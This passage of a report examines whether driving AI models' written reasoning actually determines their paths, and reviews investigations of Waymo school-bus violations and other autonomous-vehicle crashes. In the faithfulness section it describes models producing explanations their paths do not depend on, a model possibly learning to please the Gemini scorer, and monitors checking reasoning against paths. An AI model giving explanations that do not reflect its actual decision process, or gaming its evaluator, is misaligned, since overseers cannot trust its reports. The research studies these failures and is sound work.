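- An object is *active* if removing it from the last two seconds would change the car's present speed, acceleration or heading.
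- It is *dormant* if it has no effect now, but a single physically possible change within half a second could give it one.
- It is a *distractor* if it is neither.

When a car is stopped behind a loading school bus, the bus is active, a child about to step off the kerb is dormant, and a van parked across the street is a distractor. A model that stops for the right reason should be able to answer questions such as "Would the car behave differently if the van were not there?"

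Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions of this kind about scenes from nuScenes. They used a language model to propose which objects were causes, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of its scene descriptions. Chembu and colleagues then tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. The best, the general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent correctly. Guessing would score 45.8 per cent, and four models scored lower than that, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9 per cent.

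On yes-or-no questions about whether a distractor mattered, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 16.7 per cent, which is below chance. A score below chance usually means that a model tends to pick the wrong answer or gives answers the marker can't read, which counted as wrong here. The driving VLAs did worse on distractors than on active objects, while the general models did better on distractors. Chembu and colleagues conclude that training for driving teaches models to treat whatever is prominent as a cause.

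Models that understood causes better did not drive much more accurately either. Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was about −0.1. Alpamayo-1.5 ranked fourth for path accuracy but eleventh for its answers. With only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, but the result is a good reason not to infer one ability from the other.

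### Does Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affect its path?

Chembu and colleagues also changed the models' reasoning, and their result for Alpamayo-1.5 conflicts with that of Manalu and colleagues. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, they inserted five incompatible pieces of reasoning: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. If the path depended on the text, the five paths should have diverged. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together, even when they masked the cameras and the record of the car's own motion. Chembu and colleagues concluded that the part of the model that plans the path does not use the reasoning.

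| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 | 1 |
| Source of scenes | PhysicalAI-AV, in the model's usual input format | nuScenes |
| Inserted text | edited versions of the model's own sentence | five new descriptions of the scene |
| Measurement | distance in metres, less the effect of a paraphrase | whether the plotted paths visibly spread apart |
| Result | 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras | no effect |

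The number of scenes could explain much of the difference. An average shift of half a metre may come from a minority of scenes with large shifts, and a single scene with a clear view of a green light may not be one of them. A shift of half a metre is also hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long. The form of the text may matter too, because Alpamayo-1.5 learned to plan from a single sentence in a particular style.

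None of this fully explains why the text had no effect when the model had no images or motion history. A fault in how the text was inserted could explain this. Alpamayo's path planner uses internal values that the model computed while writing the words, not the words themselves. If an experimenter changes the words without recomputing those values, the path cannot change. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed them, and checked their method by reinserting the model's own text, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

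Nguyen and colleagues' results support the view that text influences how Alpamayo-1.5 drives. On an empty simulated road, inserting text about a car ahead shortened the model's planned path by 0.39 metres over two seconds. When they kept inserting it during the drive, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. On another route, the model kept describing speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four trials. It finished every trial once they gave it a text instruction to accelerate. They treat these effects as upper limits because the simulator's images looked unlike anything in the model's training, which probably made it rely more on text.

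In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) hid the reasoning from Alpamayo-1.5's path planner in unusual real scenes, such as road closures and accidents. Its driving score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10. Turning the reasoning into nonsense also did fairly little harm. These results don't show that the reasoning has no effect on the path, because the study measured how good the paths were, not how far they moved. Manalu and colleagues also found that deleting the text made almost no difference. If the images already contain everything the model needs, removing a true sentence can do little harm even though a false one can still mislead the model.

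The evidence therefore favours a real but limited influence, which grows when the images are unfamiliar. A single scene doesn't outweigh two larger experiments that found an effect. But an engineer who sees Alpamayo-1.5 output "stop because the lamps are flashing" can't assume that the flashing lamps were why it stopped.

### Training a model to mean what it writes

Reasoning is often unfaithful, and developers could try to reduce this by rewarding models when their reasoning is faithful. Alpamayo-1.5 was already trained with a reward for matching its path to its reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues found that text affected it three to five times as much as it affected Alpamayo-R1. They credit this training for the difference, but note that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

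Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, published in July, argue that matching the path to the final decision is not enough. A model could write "the bus is parked and empty, so stop" and then stop, and it would pass. They have their model write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

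- whether the description fits the images;
- whether the justification follows from the description;
- whether the decision follows from the justification;
- whether the path carries out the decision;
- whether the path also fits the justification.

The driving model earns a reward for passing these checks and for staying close to the path a human drove. Foutter and colleagues compared it with versions trained in other ways, using about 20,000 German scenes that none of the models had trained on.

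| Training reward | Reasoning consistent on all five links | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy alone | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| A language model's comparison with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio's checks and path accuracy | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Consistency was much higher than with path accuracy alone, and the path error rose by only about 4 per cent. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the results and supplied the labels for training Pinocchio, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. The version trained on expert reasoning also described the scene more accurately, and Pinocchio's own judgements were weakest on scene descriptions.

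Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare emergencies. They edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted how often a model recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason. Their model did so in about five scenes (7.6 per cent) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to support their hypothesis.

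A deeper limit is that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. By their definition, a model is faithful if its path is determined through its written reasoning. A model could compute its path directly from the images and then write a perfectly consistent explanation. Pinocchio would give that explanation a perfect score, and only an intervention on the text would show that the path didn't depend on it.

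Rewarding consistency may also make a model worse at reasoning about unusual situations. Chembu and colleagues point out that Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model of the family it was built on. They suspect that its consistency reward tied its reasoning to ordinary driving, and so penalised correct reasoning about unusual situations. OpenREAD, which earned rewards for correct answers regardless of its path, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. This hypothesis rests on a handful of models that differ in many other ways, and nobody has retrained one with the reward changed.

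### Reasoning that helps without explaining

Developers can reply that they added reasoning to make cars drive better, and that reasoning can do this without being a true explanation. Foutter and colleagues call such reasoning *functional*. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

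*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from NVIDIA (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026), suggests that written reasoning may be most useful during training. A model can learn from it and later plan without writing its reasoning out. One such model, OneVL, scored 88.8 out of 100 on a NAVSIM benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote its reasoning out scored 88.3 and took 6.58 seconds.

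Written reasoning can contain a better plan than the one the car follows. Wagner and colleagues extracted the stated actions from ten models' reasoning and carried them out using a simple model of a car's motion. Eight of the ten drove better this way than by following their own planned paths. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, which planned better paths than they described.

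This defence is convincing as far as driving is concerned, but it gives an investigator no reason to accept the text as an explanation of why a car passed a school bus. A company that relies on this defence should not present the text as such an explanation.

Comparing a model's stated reasoning with its planned path can still help identify unsafe plans. Among the 100 outputs with reliable reasoning, Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. They built a monitor that compares each path with the stated manoeuvre and the lane. It caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms. The monitor works only when the reasoning is sound, which people had to check by hand. Reasoning about lane changes passed this check in only 16 of 42 cases.

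## What investigations of driverless cars on public roads have found

Driverless taxis run by Waymo have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after news reports of an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street to the right of a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

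Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. On 20 November 2025, the school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that they had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports that in one case a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

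### Why the cars set off again

Waymo gave its explanation in a filing to the regulator, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars recognised the buses and slowed or stopped for them, but then moved off too early. The failure had four steps:

1. The car yielded to a school bus that was flashing its lights or had its stop arm out.
2. The software that predicts what other road users will do led the car to conclude that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
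3. A separate feature told the car not to impede priority vehicles, which include school buses and public buses.
4. The car drove on to get out of the way.

The feature in step 3 had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed the prediction method and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Two rules that had rarely conflicted then began to conflict regularly, because another part of the system had started to make incorrect predictions.

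The repair Waymo describes changes which rule takes priority, rather than correcting the software's error about whether the car is blocking the bus. Staying still for a signalling school bus now comes before getting out of its way. This is the safer choice because the car will wait even if the software makes the same error again, and a bus stays stopped while children are boarding. The change resembles reordering two rules in a rulebook, although Waymo has not published how its software represents them.

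The recall report does not explain why testing before the August release missed the conflict, and it does not mention Atlanta. The first event on Waymo's list happened on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but that car slowed to 5 mph and kept going, while NHTSA says the car in Atlanta stopped.

### The repair and the incidents after it

Waymo installed the new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. A software recall like this is a formal notice to the regulator, and no car had to go back to a garage. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, and reported no collisions.

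Five of the first 19 violations in Austin came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the school district about its software updates. The district took these five as proof that the updates weren't working, but they are weak evidence of that because some of the cars may not have received the new software yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, that Waymo refused.

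In December, Waymo collected data on how the district's buses look and signal. A district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the company had brought two cars to a four-hour session with seven buses, and that "another two or three violations" followed. By late January, the number of incidents in Austin had reached at least 24, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, summarising a report in The Verge. These later incidents happened well after every car had the new software.

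### The question the car asked

The best-documented incident happened in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of it by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls. An empty Waymo approached a school bus that was loading children on the other side of an undivided road. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

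The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose two stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The car had the right rule and sent the worker the right question, but the worker's answer was wrong and the car acted on it. The earlier calculation of the value of asking a human implies that a single "no" should not be enough for a car to proceed when it already has good evidence that a bus is loading. The NTSB has not published the car's confidence level, what the worker could see, or whether the software weighs a worker's answer against other evidence or accepts it as fact.

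Senator Edward J. Markey's office surveyed seven companies about such workers, and its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, suggests two possible reasons for the mistake. The first is that the worker might not have held a US driving licence. This seems unlikely, since the worker was in Michigan and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. The second is a slow connection. Waymo gave its average delay as 150 milliseconds for workers in the US and 250 for those overseas. A delay of 150 milliseconds can't explain a wrong answer about a bus that kept its signals on throughout, though a frozen or blurred picture could.

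All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said the car can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate", but on 12 January a Waymo car did not reject the dangerous advice it received. None of the companies would disclose how often their cars ask for help.

Waymo says its remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines.

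### The second federal inquiry

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

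The repair could have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it. If violations ran at 1.5 a week for the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, and then at a quarter of that rate for 40 school weeks, there would be about 14 before the repair and 15 after it. NHTSA has not said which dates its count covers, so outsiders cannot work out the real rates.

Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds. A citation requires someone to record and report the violation, and the police to act on it. Waymo's own recall report lists an event that the company found through its monitoring but that led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

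| Incidents | Where the failure arose | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 12 citations, September to November 2025 | the car misjudged the situation, and the wrong rule prevailed | why testing missed it |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | a wrong human answer, which the car accepted | the car's own estimate and the worker's view |
| Austin, 14 and 19 January 2026 | unknown | whether the cars asked for help |
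| Others that NHTSA counted after the repair | unknown | their number, dates and causes |

### A pedestrian in Tempe

The first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the issues that investigators examined, including the software's limits, Uber's safety culture and government policy on testing.

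According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

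The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second before responding. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms, but it held up the decision to brake, where a delay does the most harm. Uber relied on the safety driver to act during such delays, but the driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

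### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. In a blog post three days later, Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote workers, and there were so many requests at once that the answers came late.

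The rule was right and the cars could detect that the lights were out, but the switching rule made too many cars depend on too few people at once. If 700 cars send a question to 70 workers and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last car waits more than three minutes. Testing the procedure on one car at a time will not reveal this delay.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This fix gives the cars more information about their context instead of adding staff to answer their questions. The cars will send staff fewer questions, but they will also decide more doubtful cases without human help. The account of the cause comes from Waymo itself.

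### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. The first federal summary, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), described a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which used video, differs somewhat. It describes five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front.

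The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, below the limit of 25. Waymo says that the car braked to under 6 mph before the impact, and that by the company's own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Education Week, 2026). The model covers how quickly the car reacted, but NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at that hour.

The speed limit was 15 mph in the stretch of school zone that had ended 40 feet earlier. At that speed, the car would have stopped just short of the girl if it had begun braking at the same point and just as hard. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Here that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, enough to stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph.

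If there was a fault, it was that the specification required too little caution in that context. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so its location was a good reason to expect children. Neither agency has published a conclusion.

### What the investigators worked from

| Case | Evidence that investigators or the company have described |
|---|---|
| Atlanta school bus | video in news reports |
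| Austin school bus, 12 January | cameras on the bus, the wording of the car's question and the reply |
| Tempe | the car's logs, video of the driver, phone records, interviews |
| San Francisco | Waymo's account of its own fleet |
| Santa Monica | a school security camera and the car's cameras |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December 2025, gives the fullest list of the information a regulator wants. For each school-bus incident without a crash, Waymo must provide video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, and video of any remote assistance. It must show this footage beside a synchronised rendering of the car's planned path, the paths the car predicted for other road users, and the car's speed. It must also briefly explain each decision, and provide further views of the car's perception and planning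 if the video does not make the behaviour clear.

None of the letter's 12 requests mentions an explanation method from research, such as saliency maps or policy graphs. Neither agency has described using one in any of these cases, though Waymo may have used such methods internally. The requests cover any simulations Waymo ran, but they don't require it to change one part of a scene and run the software again.

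Investigators need such methods less when a car stores its intermediate conclusions, because an engineer can look up whether the software recorded that it was blocking a priority vehicle. But the record does not prove that this conclusion caused the car's behaviour. Waymo could test its explanation by replaying the autumn incidents in simulation with the old prediction method and everything else unchanged. If the simulated cars waited, the new method was the cause. Waymo says that it validated the repair before installing it, but it hasn't published the tests.

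### Crash rates and school buses

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. This 92 per cent reduction matches the result of a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues. In an earlier study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

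Waymo produced or helped produce all of these comparisons and chose the human benchmarks. Even so, the differences are large enough that modest errors in a benchmark would not remove them.

They are weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses, because passing one rarely causes a crash. A fleet could pass every signalling bus it met and still have an excellent injury record for years. The data for the 56.7 million miles also end in January 2025, before Waymo released the software that caused the fault. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman argues more generally that miles driven on earlier software are poor evidence about new behaviour.

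The two sides disagree about school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Koopman roughly estimates that their record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. An Austin school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". According to Koopman, 2 per cent of ticketed drivers in Austin reoffend.

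That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since one driver meets far fewer school buses than a whole fleet running the same software. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets. NHTSA asked Waymo in a letter how many times each of its vehicles had met a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public.

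A reader of Koopman's article asked whether a technology that saves lives overall should be allowed to do worse in a few rare situations. The Austin school district proposed a less stark choice, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours on school days until it had solved one problem. If Waymo's crash figures are right, a pause would have carried risks too, because human drivers would have made many of those trips instead, at some of the busiest times of day.
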